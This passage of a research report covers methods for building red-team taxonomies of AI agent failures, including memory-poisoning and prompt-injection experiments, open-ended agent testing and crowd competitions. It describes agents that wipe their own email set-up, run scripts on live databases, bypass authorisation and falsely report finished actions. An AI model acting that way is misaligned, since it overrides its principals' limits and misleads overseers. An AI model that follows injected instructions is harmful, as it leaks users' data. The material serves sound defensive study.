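Researchers commonly stop interviewing at saturation, when further interviews produce nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to a 1967 book by the sociologists Glaser and Strauss. They meant the point at which new data no longer helps develop a category in a theory. Researchers now use the term more loosely, for any kind of interview study.

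*Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022), a review of 23 articles, found that studies using real interview data reached saturation after only 9 to 17 interviews, particularly if the participants were similar and the questions narrow. Varied groups need more interviews. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one analysis in which a fairly uniform group reached saturation by the twelfth interview, and another in which themes that cut across several cultures took 20 to 40.

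The same paper describes a stopping rule from Francis and colleagues that a red team could easily adopt. The team decides in advance on the size of a first batch, for instance ten interviews, then continues until a set number in a row, for instance three, add nothing new. It should also publish a graph of how many categories it had after each interview, so readers can judge whether the curve flattened. Lyu and colleagues used a similar but less formal approach. They reviewed their findings after the 5th, 10th and 15th interviews, thought they were close to saturation after 18, and stopped when two more brought no major findings.

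These numbers need adjusting for a failure taxonomy because framework authors, deployers, security staff and incident responders aren't a uniform group. If each role needed its own 9 to 17 interviews, the total would be 36 to 68, although fewer might be enough because the roles overlap.

A taxonomy also needs more detail than a list of topics. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) recommends nine interviews for finding the themes but 24 for "meaning saturation", the point at which researchers understand the themes and have stopped learning new things about them. Writing an entry with definite system conditions requires something closer to meaning saturation. After nine interviews, a team may know that approval steps go wrong without knowing the different ways they do.

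Rare failures are a bigger difficulty. Suppose that a share p of practitioners have seen a certain failure, that the team picks its interviewees at random, and that everyone who has seen the failure mentions it. The chance that n interviews all miss it is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 30% of practitioners have seen a failure, a team that interviews 12 of them will miss it only about 1% of the time. If 5% have seen it, the team will miss it 54% of the time, and would need 59 interviews to have a 95% chance of hearing about it. The three-interview stopping rule offers little protection, since three practitioners in a row will not mention such a failure 86% of the time. Saturation is therefore reasonable evidence that a team has heard about the common failures, but not that it has heard about the rare ones, which can be severe.

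In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke question whether saturation is a useful concept for thematic analysis, a common way of finding patterns in interviews. They also disagree with attempts to turn it into a required number of interviews. This matters to a red team because whether an answer counts as new depends on how finely the team divides its categories. A team with one broad category for "agent exceeded its authority" will reach saturation sooner than a team that splits it into five, even if both hear the same interviews.

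### What red teamers say about their own work

In two interview studies, red teamers described how they work. Both studies concern red teaming of generative AI in general, so they don't provide failure modes for agents, but they show how a list of failures can become too narrow.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people for 40 to 60 minutes each about datasets of prompts designed to make language models misbehave. Twelve had created such datasets and ten had reused them. People who reused a dataset usually kept its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. One interviewee did question them, and removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known test set because he disagreed with the labels. Several datasets can therefore define harm the same way only because their categories come from the same earlier dataset.

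The test format also limited what people could find. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 worked on single-turn attacks (one message and one reply), although some knew that a longer conversation could succeed where a single request failed. A list of failures based on their work would miss many agent failures, because the harm may appear only after several steps.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines the companies and institutions around red teams through interviews with 17 people in China who worked in red teaming or close to it. The first two interviews served to refine the questions. Eleven people said that red teaming began only after the software was finished, and four said that it sometimes came just before release, when a serious finding is expensive to fix. One red teamer's boss hinted that they should let the defending blue team win. Another team found a way to pause the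 sensors that fed a weather-prediction system, and managers ordered it to stop the attacks.

Red teaming also had less dramatic limits. One outside expert tested a government chatbot against an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, so the test covered only harms that someone had already written down. An interviewee also thought internal red teamers became less creative because they knew how their colleagues had trained the model and let that knowledge guide their search for bugs.

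Test records would show which failures a team found, but probably not which attacks a manager stopped or which parts of the system the team had learned not to test. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, so the findings may not apply to an established team at a large company. The findings still give any company a reason to ask its own testers, in private, what they didn't get to test.

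### Weaknesses and remedies

The people who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, 16 of them from industry. Only three of those 16 accepted, compared with 19 of the other 60, and 15 of the 22 participants were PhD students. Lyu and colleagues had the opposite imbalance, with 15 of their 20 interviewees at big technology companies. Setting a minimum for each kind of participant and publishing the number of refusals both help, but researchers still can't know what the people who refused would have said.

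Trade secrecy is one reason outside practitioners refuse interviews. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that non-disclosure agreements and competition made developers at other companies reluctant to take part, while people at the researchers' own organisation were more willing to share details. A company's red team will have the same difficulty, especially with competitors, whose agents it knows least about. Pan and colleagues used interviewers with no ties to the participating organisations. A company could go further and pay a university to run the interviews and pass on only anonymised descriptions of failures.

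Documents reduce idealised recall, but the interviewer can still misunderstand what happened. To guard against this, Lyu and colleagues sent their full draft to 15 interviewees. Eight replied, and all of them agreed with the findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because seven didn't answer and it is easy to agree with a draft in general terms. A red team building a taxonomy could send each person the entry based on their account and ask whether its conditions are right.

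Finally, interviews don't measure how often a failure happens. Lee and colleagues report that 19 of 35 developers discussed inaccurate models and eight discussed agents breaking their rules, but those counts reflect what was on the developers' minds. To address this, researchers often follow interviews with a larger survey. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit their agents to do, used 18 interviews to find the themes and a survey of 115 people to quantify them. A survey can estimate what share of practitioners have seen a failure, if the sample is representative. But someone who has seen a failure once may have run the agent ten or ten thousand times, so a rate per task has to come from logs or tests.

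## What does a red team's own testing contribute?

In its own tests, a red team can cause a failure, repeat it and change one part of the system at a time to find out what the failure depends on. It usually can't do this with a failure that a practitioner describes, because the failure has already happened, on a system the team can't access. The team can also count how often an attack works in its tests, which it can't do through interviews.

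### From an engagement to a record

An engagement produces chat logs, traces and screenshots. To compare them with results from other engagements, the team has to turn them into records with the same fields. Bullwinkel and colleagues published the form that Microsoft's red team uses, and illustrated it with an assistant that summarises a user's emails.

| Field | What the team writes down | In the email example |
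|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete application under test | An assistant that summarises emails |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method at each stage and the exact steps for repeating it | The scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model has trouble telling instructions from data |
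| Impact | The consequences | Stolen data or malware, depending on the link |

The actor can also be an ordinary user, so the form works for failures without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues filled it in for five tests. In one, the testers played a person in distress who turns to a chatbot. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people without mentioning gender, and recorded the model's bias as the weakness. A third record describes a conventional software bug in a video-processing application. Microsoft presents the form as a common way to interpret and share safety and security findings.

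However, the form has no field for the failure mode. Someone still has to work out what the system did wrong from the technique, the weakness and the impact.

A taxonomy also needs two details that have no field of their own. The first is the testers' access, meaning what they could see and change. If testers can cause a failure just by sending an email, so can anyone else, but if they first had to edit the assistant's instructions, the finding is about a design choice. The second is the conditions of success, meaning the features that must be present for the failure to occur. A team can find these by repeating a successful attack with one feature changed at a time and noting when it stops working. Failed attempts are also worth recording because they help show the limits of these conditions.

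Microsoft developed the form on a mix of products. According to the security news outlet SC Media, the mix was 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. The form doesn't include memory, permissions or approval steps. A team that tests agents should probably add these under "system", since an agent's failures often depend on them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that a red team first ask what harm the product could do in the settings where people will use it, then look for ways to cause that harm. This keeps testers from spending time on clever attacks with trivial results, but it also means they mostly look for harms they have already imagined.

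### One poisoned email

The memory-poisoning experiment in Microsoft's 2025 whitepaper shows how much a test can reveal about a failure beyond its name. Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The assistant could reply to each incoming email, ignore it or notify the user. Its memory had separate parts for procedures, past events and facts. The assistant decided for itself what to store and when to look something up.

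The attack was a single email that arrived before all the others. It looked like a routine work question but included an instruction to pass future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored the instruction in its memory. The team then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten for each of the three actions. The ten that called for a reply all concerned internal code, so they should have triggered the planted instruction.

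The attack worked in four of those ten cases. In the other six, the assistant replied without checking its memory, so it never came across the instruction. The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions to tell it to search its memory before responding to any email. After this change, the assistant always checked, and it forwarded the correspondence more than 80% of the time.

The first result is very imprecise because it comes from only ten emails. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 10 is about 17% to 69% (Wilson's method). Bryan and colleagues don't give a count for the second result. If they used the same ten emails once each, "more than 80%" means at least nine, and the interval for nine is about 60% to 98%. The two intervals overlap, so the counts alone are weak evidence of how much the change mattered. The team's analysis of the individual runs is more convincing,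 because they found that the assistant had not consulted its memory in the failed cases and that this stopped happening after the change.

In the sample scenario of the whitepaper's entry for memory poisoning, the agent recalls the planted instruction every time it sends an email. The real assistant often didn't, and that difference is what the test added. Together with the design of the assistant, the result suggests four conditions for this version of the failure:

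- The agent can store text from an outsider's message without anyone's approval.
- Nothing checks whether a stored memory is a legitimate instruction.
- The agent consults its memory before it acts.
- The agent can send information outside the company.

The team varied only the third condition, so the other three are inferences from how the team built the assistant. Developers can't simply remove the third condition, because an agent that doesn't consult its memory gets little benefit from having one, so they have to work on the others.

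The result also shows why a success rate alone can mislead. Suppose a different assistant forwarded nothing in ten attempts because it rarely read its memory. A team that recorded only "0 out of 10" would think the assistant was resistant, and a later update that made it use its memory more could expose every user. The team should record whether the model read the planted text and ignored it, or never read it.

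The attacker in this scenario can only send an email, but the red team rewrote the assistant's instructions. The figure of over 80% is therefore the risk for a developer who chooses to make the assistant consult its memory. An outsider attacking the original version couldn't reach it.

Bryan and colleagues found that the wording of the planted instruction affected how easy the attack was to detect. With one version, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, but a different wording made the forwarding much harder to notice. They also found that the poisoned memory had no noticeable effect on how the assistant handled unrelated emails, so users would see no general drop in quality to alert them.

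These percentages may not hold for current assistants, since a newer model might refuse the planted instruction or use its memory more reliably. The test conditions stay useful longer because a team can recreate them and rerun the test.

### Looking for one failure or for any failure

Bryan and colleagues knew which failure they were looking for before they began. This kind of directed testing is good for finding the conditions under which a failure occurs, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure nobody has thought of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead invited researchers to break a group of agents in any way they could. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a public competition, which gives a large crowd of attackers fixed targets and prizes.

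| | Bryan and colleagues | Shapira and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One email assistant on GPT-4o | Six agents on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, with real email, chat and their own virtual machines | Agents on 22 different models, with simulated tools |
| Testers | Microsoft's red team | 20 AI researchers | Almost 2,000 participants, competing for $171,800 |
| Duration | Not given | Two weeks | 8 March to 6 April 2025 |
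| Task | Make the assistant forward emails about code | Find anything that goes wrong | Cause specified violations in 44 scenarios |
| Result | 4 successes in 10, then over 80% | 11 case studies of failures and 5 of attempts that didn't go as planned | Over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts |

### Two weeks of open-ended testing

Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Each agent had an owner, but other people could reach it by email or chat. The agents could use any tool on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. The researchers focused on failures arising from memory, tools, communication and delegated authority, and left out ordinary model errors unless they affected real users.

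In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent that wasn't theirs and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After repeated requests and with the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email set-up, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

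This case doesn't fit neatly into any of Microsoft's 27 entries. *Excessive agency* could cover the drastic step but not the false report of success. Shapira and colleagues found the same gap between reports and actions in another test, which ended with an agent announcing more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answering the next person who wrote. A directed test for data leaks or destructive actions might easily miss such a failure, because nobody would be comparing the agent's reports with its actions.

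The open-ended test also revealed conditions that a short attempt would have missed. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed. One changed their display name to the owner's in a channel where the agent had already talked with them, and the agent detected that the account number was different. The same trick worked in a new private channel. Because the agent no longer had the earlier conversation, it accepted the name and followed orders to delete its memory and instruction files. The failure therefore depends on the agent not carrying a trust decision from one conversation to the next, which is more useful to know than that the agent is vulnerable to impersonation.

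Small differences in a request also affected what an agent disclosed. One agent refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but returned the full text of the email containing it when asked for that instead. Attempts to trap agents in endless activity gave mixed results. An agent told to watch its files until nothing changed stopped by itself after about three minutes. Two agents told to keep answering each other continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that models process.

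One of the cases extends the memory-poisoning experiment. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for its chat server and to store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added instructions that led the agent to remove people from the server and try to shut down other agents. Bryan and colleagues had suggested requiring outside approval for every change to memory, but that would not have caught these later edits, because the link in memory stayed the same. A taxonomy based only on the email experiment could easily miss this version of memory poisoning, in which the stored entry is harmless when the agent saves it.

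The five unsuccessful attempts are also informative. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake commands and tags to claim special authority. In another attempt, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same chat account. If an impostor had controlled the account, this check would have failed. A team that recorded only "attack resisted" would have missed this weakness.

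Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures could happen, which takes only one example. They didn't try to measure how often the failures happen, and they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate success rates from the case studies. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because the software's scheduled tasks often failed to run. Some of the failures may disappear with better engineering. For example, an agent with a working delete button might never have wiped its email set-up. It might still give false reports, though, so it helps to record the wiped set-up and the false reports as separate failures.

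### A crowd with fixed targets

The public competition took place on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, and the UK AI Security Institute and several large AI companies sponsored it. The organisers chose four kinds of violation in advance: leaking confidential information, adopting harmful objectives, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. Each scenario had a specific goal and criteria for success. An automated judge assessed the attempts first, and human experts could review appeals.

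The competition was large enough for Zou and colleagues to compare routes of attack. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, against 5.7% for attacks through direct chat. For prohibited actions, the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. This supports Bryan and colleagues' view that indirect injection may be the most significant failure for agents. However, part of the difference may come from the scenarios. Each example that Zou and colleagues publish is labelled for one route or the other, so the two routes may have been tested on different goals, some of which may have been easier.

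The success rate depends heavily on what is counted. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. The organisers' overall rate is 12.7% because they divided by sessions instead. At least one attempt succeeded for every model and every target behaviour. A taxonomy entry that cites a success rate without its unit could therefore be off by a large factor.

The count of 62,000 successes also overstates the number of different failures, because many attacks were close copies that participants had adapted to new goals. Prizes for the number of successes gave them a reason to do this. One template, with only the harmful task swapped out, worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Successful attacks often worked on other models too, particularly those from the same company.

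Zou and colleagues identified several common attack techniques, such as imitating the system's own rules, faking the model's reasoning or pretending that a new session had begun. The competition couldn't produce new categories of violation in the same way, because participants earned nothing for a failure outside the organisers' goals. If an agent had falsely reported that it had deleted a file, nobody would have had a reason to submit it. This kind of competition is useful for finding how many ways there are to cause a known failure and which models share it, but less useful for finding failures that aren't already on the list.

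### How instructions change the results

Testers looking for the same harm in the same system may get different instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found 13 ways in which instructions and exercise set-ups differed. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from no definition of harm to a list of categories with criteria for each.

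The team then tested some of these differences. It took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including one from the competition that Zou and colleagues describe, and had a language model rewrite them at three levels of detail for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. For physical harm, the broad version named only the general area, the intermediate one specified loss of life, and the most detailed one named a particular poison.

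This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 versions of the instructions. For each version, another copy of the model wrote 100 attacks and refined them automatically. The team aimed the attacks at five openly available models, for a total of 22,500. Removing cases where a model failed to respond properly left 20,812. A different AI model rated each response on a ten-point scale, and a rating of six or more counted as a success.

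| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail about the risk | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, detailed 17.3% | Only psychological harm recovered at the most detailed level (20.7%, 16.0%, 22.7%) |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Short instructions did better than long ones after adjusting for other differences |
| Examples of harm | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | The original five sets determined which versions had examples |
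| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | The same problem, and the weakest statistical evidence of the four (p = 0.042) |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a model's safety refusals. They think short instructions let the attacker draw on its existing knowledge and long ones supply helpful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping enough. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

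The evidence is also uneven because the team directly controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but only observed length, examples and definitions in the rewritten instructions. There were just five original sets, so the ones with examples may have worked better for an unrelated reason.

Most of the effects are modest. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The comparison also depends on the five models the team chose, since including a much stronger or weaker target could have increased the effect of changing models. The main patterns recurred when the team repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as the attacker, and again with that model as the target.

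Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their experiment only partly supports this, because it measured how often attacks succeeded after the instructions had named a harm. It didn't let attackers choose their own harms, so it couldn't show which ones they would overlook. But there is good support for the weaker conclusion that a team's instructions may partly explain why it finds few failures of some kind, and this conclusion is important for a taxonomy.

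Feffer and colleagues used simulated attackers, and their targets were language models answering prompts, not agents with tools and memory. Human testers may respond to instructions differently, since they can ask what an instruction means, ignore it or notice something unexpected while following it. A hired red teamer is also unlikely to refuse the job, as the attacking model did until the researchers turned off its reasoning mode. The researchers say their simulations can't replace studies with people. For a red team that tests agents, the exact percentages are therefore less useful than the advice to publish the instructions with the results.

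### When the taxonomy becomes the instructions

When a red team plans its engagements from a taxonomy, its testers try to cause the failures it lists, and the team files what they find under the same headings. By the next revision, those headings have many new cases and look well supported, while failures outside the taxonomy have none. The team could easily take this as evidence that the taxonomy is nearly complete, even though its testers looked only for failures already in it.

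The loop can occur even when testers don't deliberately ignore new failures. Suppose a tester is checking whether an email assistant leaks a file. The assistant doesn't send the file but tells the user that it did. The tester was looking for a leak, so they mark the attempt as unsuccessful. If they mention the false report, a colleague may file it under *hallucinations* because that is the nearest heading. Either way, the team's records won't show that the taxonomy needs a new category.

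In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a tool from their company, Dreadnode, that designs and runs attacks from a plain-language request. It then automatically assigns the findings to existing frameworks from OWASP, MITRE and NIST. This saves work, but unless a person reads the trace, a new kind of failure could be labelled as an old one and go unnoticed.

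None of these studies follows a taxonomy through several rounds of testing, so the size of the effect is unknown. An entry might also both help and hinder testers. Microsoft's entries combine a definition with a sample scenario, and in Feffer and colleagues' simulations, definitions were associated with fewer successes and examples with more.

A team can limit the problem by having testers do part of each engagement without the taxonomy. Some testers could work for the first few days with only a description of the product and its users, then receive the taxonomy and test the categories they haven't covered. They should write down what the agent did before choosing a category, and should be allowed to choose "none of these". If the team also stores the testers' instructions with each record, it can later check whether a category has many cases because the failure is common or because every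 tester was told to look for it.

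## How do separate observations become categories?

After its interviews and tests, a red team has notes on failures that vary in wording and detail. Social scientists turn such material into categories by coding it, which means attaching short labels to passages and then grouping the labels. Microsoft hasn't explained how it formed the categories in its 2025 taxonomy. Several research groups have published their methods for coding agent failures and measured how consistently people could apply the resulting categories.

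### The stages of coding

Many of these groups use some form of grounded theory, the method Glaser and Strauss described in their 1967 book. Its main rule is that categories should come from the data rather than from a theory the researcher already holds. Strauss and Juliet Corbin later divided the work into three stages.

In *open coding*, the researcher reads the material closely and labels whatever seems relevant, without trying to fit the labels together. In *axial coding*, they work out how the labels relate, for instance which describe conditions and which describe consequences. In *selective coding*, they choose a central idea and organise the other categories around it. Throughout, they use *constant comparison*, comparing each new case with earlier cases under the same label and changing the label or its definition if the cases don't match.

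Researchers often borrow part of a taxonomy's structure. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 16 themes from 700 open-ended descriptions of failures, then arranged the themes in four stages taken from an existing theory of how people reach understanding in conversation.

### Five observations, two categories

The five observations below are invented, although the first continues the earlier example of the hospital's glove order. A real team would need many more.

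| | Source | What happened | First labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interview, hospital group | A manager approved 40 boxes of gloves. The supplier had run out, so the agent ordered 40 cases elsewhere under the same approval | Wrong quantity; changed supplier; old approval accepted |
| 2 | Test log, coding agent | A user approved a clean-up script for a test database. The script failed there, so the agent ran it on the live database | Changed target; no second request |
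| 3 | Interview, travel firm | The hotel's website timed out. The agent told the customer that it had cancelled the booking, and the hotel charged them | Invented cancellation; customer charged |
| 4 | Test log, email assistant | A file was too large to send. The assistant told the user that it had sent the file | Error left out; claimed success |
| 5 | Test log, email assistant | A user approved an email to three people. One address failed, so the assistant used the department's mailing list, then reported that only the three had received it | Changed recipients; no second request; report doesn't match log |

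The interview about the gloves had already suggested a failure mode in which an agent carries approval over to an action that has changed. The second case also fits this failure mode, although it involves no supplier or quantity.

The third case initially looks like a hallucination, but it looks more like a false report when compared with the fourth. The team therefore drafts the definition "the agent says that an unfinished action is finished". The fifth case doesn't fit this draft because the assistant did send the email. Rather than create another category, the team widens the definition to any account of the agent's actions that the records contradict. It then has to check that cases 3 and 4 still fit.

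In axial coding, the team separates conditions, failures and effects. "Customer charged" is an effect, so it doesn't belong in a definition. In every case, the agent's first attempt had run into an obstacle, a shared condition missing from all the first labels. Testers can recreate this condition by making a tool return an error, then watch what the agent does and says.

In selective coding, the central idea could be that a person overseeing the agent is mistaken about what it is doing. That idea becomes the heading for both failure modes.

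| | Approval carried over to a changed action | False report of the agent's own action |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The agent does something materially different from what a person approved, and the system accepts the old approval | The agent describes its own action in a way that the trace or the affected system contradicts |
| Don't use it if | Nobody gave an approval (consider excessive agency), or the request hid the relevant detail (insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent) | A tool wrongly returned "success" and the agent repeated it, or the false statement isn't about the agent's own actions (consider hallucinations) |
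| Cases | 1 (interview), 2 and 5 (tests) | 3 (interview), 4 and 5 (tests) |

Case 5 appears in both categories because each of its two failures could have happened without the other. The "don't use it if" row contains the boundary rules. Where possible, they name the neighbouring category, so a tester who rejects one category knows which to check next.

### Measuring agreement

To find out whether other people can apply the categories, a team can have two testers sort the same cases independently. The simplest measure is the share on which they agree, but this is misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

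κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two testers sort 100 records into four categories and agree on 80. Both put 40 records in the first category, 30 in the second, 20 in the third and 10 in the fourth. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30 of the records. So:

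κ = (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.71

The testers got about 71% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect". Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more raters. It averages the agreement between pairs of raters and calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels.

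A high kappa shows that these raters, using these definitions, made much the same decisions about these cases. It doesn't show that the decisions were right, since the raters may share a misunderstanding. It also doesn't show that the categories are useful or complete, since two people could reach a kappa of 1 by sorting failures by day of the week.

Kappa is also hard to interpret if almost every case gets the same label. If two raters each answer "yes" 97% of the time, they will agree on about 94% of cases by chance, so they can't do much better than chance. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), three reviewers judged whether each of 232 aviation safety narratives described an event. They agreed unanimously on 94.4% of the narratives, but kappa was only 0.052. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026)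 has a similar result for ratings of AI safety studies. Nearly 79% of the ratings fell in one category, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.24, while a coefficient designed for such uneven data gave 0.67. A team should therefore publish the raw agreement and the frequency of each label along with kappa.

Small samples also make agreement between raters hard to measure. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared one author's severity ratings for 18 defects with those of a panel of language models. Kappa was 0.46, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.008 to 0.811, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to almost perfect.

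### MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), one of the best-known taxonomies built with grounded theory. Its 14 failure modes came from experts' analysis of about 150 traces from systems in which several agents work together. They fall into three groups. The first covers problems with the system's specification and design, such as an agent repeating steps or losing the conversation history. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input. The third covers failures to check the work or to stop at the right time.

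MAST's kappa of 0.88 is the average from the final rounds of an exercise in which three annotators labelled 15 traces, not all 150. Between rounds, they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. This is a sensible way to improve definitions, but it means 0.88 measures how well three people agreed after working on the problem together. People who have only the written definitions might agree less.

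The researchers then had a language model label far more traces than people could read. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes a dataset of over 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. When tested against human labels that the researchers had held back, the automatic labeller reached a kappa of 0.77 with examples in its instructions and 0.58 without them. The 0.77 figure is therefore more relevant than 0.88 to anyone using the large dataset. If the labeller consistently confuses the same two failure modes, a bigger dataset won't remove those errors.

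Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 on systems they hadn't used to build the taxonomy. Their introduction seems to attribute this score to the automatic labeller, but their description of the method attributes it to another round of human annotation. If human annotators did produce the score, it is better evidence than the 0.88 that people can apply MAST to unfamiliar systems.

MAST's categories still depend on the kind of system the traces came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private context, and found that three of MAST's 14 modes, including loss of the conversation history, had no counterpart in that setting. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) built a broader taxonomy from research papers and GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. By its own mapping, 63% of the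 failures from GitHub belonged to types that MAST doesn't have. Many of those failures involved a single agent or an outside service, which MAST wasn't meant to cover.

### Learning from low agreement

For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems using four categories. One category covers runs that repeat themselves or stop making progress, and agreement on its first labels was only 0.374 (Fleiss' kappa). When the researchers settled the final labels, they added 123 category decisions, 86 of them in this category. They concluded that the category's boundary was the taxonomy's main ambiguity and wrote an explicit rule for it.

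An agent that retries a failed command is behaving sensibly, but one that retries it 50 times is stuck. A definition that only mentions "repetition" doesn't set a boundary between the two. A rule could require, for instance, three identical calls with no new information between them. The number is arbitrary, but two testers can apply it the same way.

Li and colleagues had similar trouble in a pilot, where kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of unclear boundary cases. They rewrote the codebook and its boundary rules, and a second person then labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, depending on where the cases came from and what the annotators were labelling. These figures are lower than MAST's, but they come from many more cases and from a check made after the rules were fixed.

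Rules work best when they refer to something a rater can see. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters agreed on 29 of 30 cases, which the researchers attribute to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts needed five rounds to reach a kappa of 0.85, and still found it harder to agree about an agent's depth of thought than about whether its code contradicted its report.

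### Combining papers with field reports

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) combined evidence about coding assistants from research papers and from GitHub issues, which are reports filed by users. They searched 68,816 papers from 22 conferences and journals and kept 185. They also collected 16,586 issues and confirmed 547 as safety failures. "Safety" here means unintended harm during ordinary use, so the taxonomy doesn't require an attacker.

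The first author drew up an initial codebook from the papers, then open-coded 118 issues. Two more annotators joined for a training round of 100 issues. All three then coded the rest and could still add new labels. In axial coding, they merged "infinite loops" and "memory leaks" into "resource exhaustion". Selective coding produced seven broad dimensions containing 33 types of failure.

Starting with categories from the papers saves time, but annotators could then force new failures into familiar categories. Al Hasan and Biswas reduced this risk by continuing with open coding. This seems to have worked, since several of the largest categories did not come from any of the papers.

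| Failure | GitHub issues | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive operations | 134 | 0 |
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 0 |
| Deception (claiming an action without evidence of it) | 86 | 0 |
| Secrets leakage | 44 | 13 |
| Package hallucination (using software packages that don't exist) | 1 | 6 |

A taxonomy based only on the papers would have missed the first three rows, while one based only on the issues would have included just one case of package hallucination. Researchers may have studied the failures that show zeros here, because the search ended in December 2025 and kept only papers mainly about code generation, which excluded work on agents in general.

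The selection of issues also affected the categories, which is partly why the two taxonomies differ. Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks because most of the frameworks' issues concerned user interfaces, local set-up and connections to other software, whereas Li and colleagues kept failures of outside tools and services. These failures became their largest category from GitHub, with 26.3% of cases.

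The reported kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 come from samples of 30 and 39 issues and measure agreement between the new annotators and the first author, who had trained them. They show that the training worked, but a team that downloads the definitions can't assume that its own testers will agree as closely.

### One label or several

*AgentRx* (2026) gives each failed run one label, for the step where the critical failure occurred. This makes results easy to count and points developers to one thing to repair. But people first have to agree on which step was critical. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators chose the same point of failure in only 74% of cases.

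Al Hasan and Biswas allowed several labels per incident because many incidents contained several failures. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, did the same for debates between agents, which might begin with misused evidence and end with the group agreeing too early. Because one debate can have several labels, the percentages don't add up to 100. In their data, for example, 94.9% of failed debates included a failure to recover from a mistake and 83.4% included a problem with reaching consensus. Measuring agreement also takes more work when several labels are allowed. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) treats each category as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculates a kappa for each one.

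For a red team, the best compromise is probably to allow several labels per case and mark one as primary. The team can then count cases by primary label without overlap, and use secondary labels to record failures that a single label would leave out, such as the false report in case 5.

### When to split or merge

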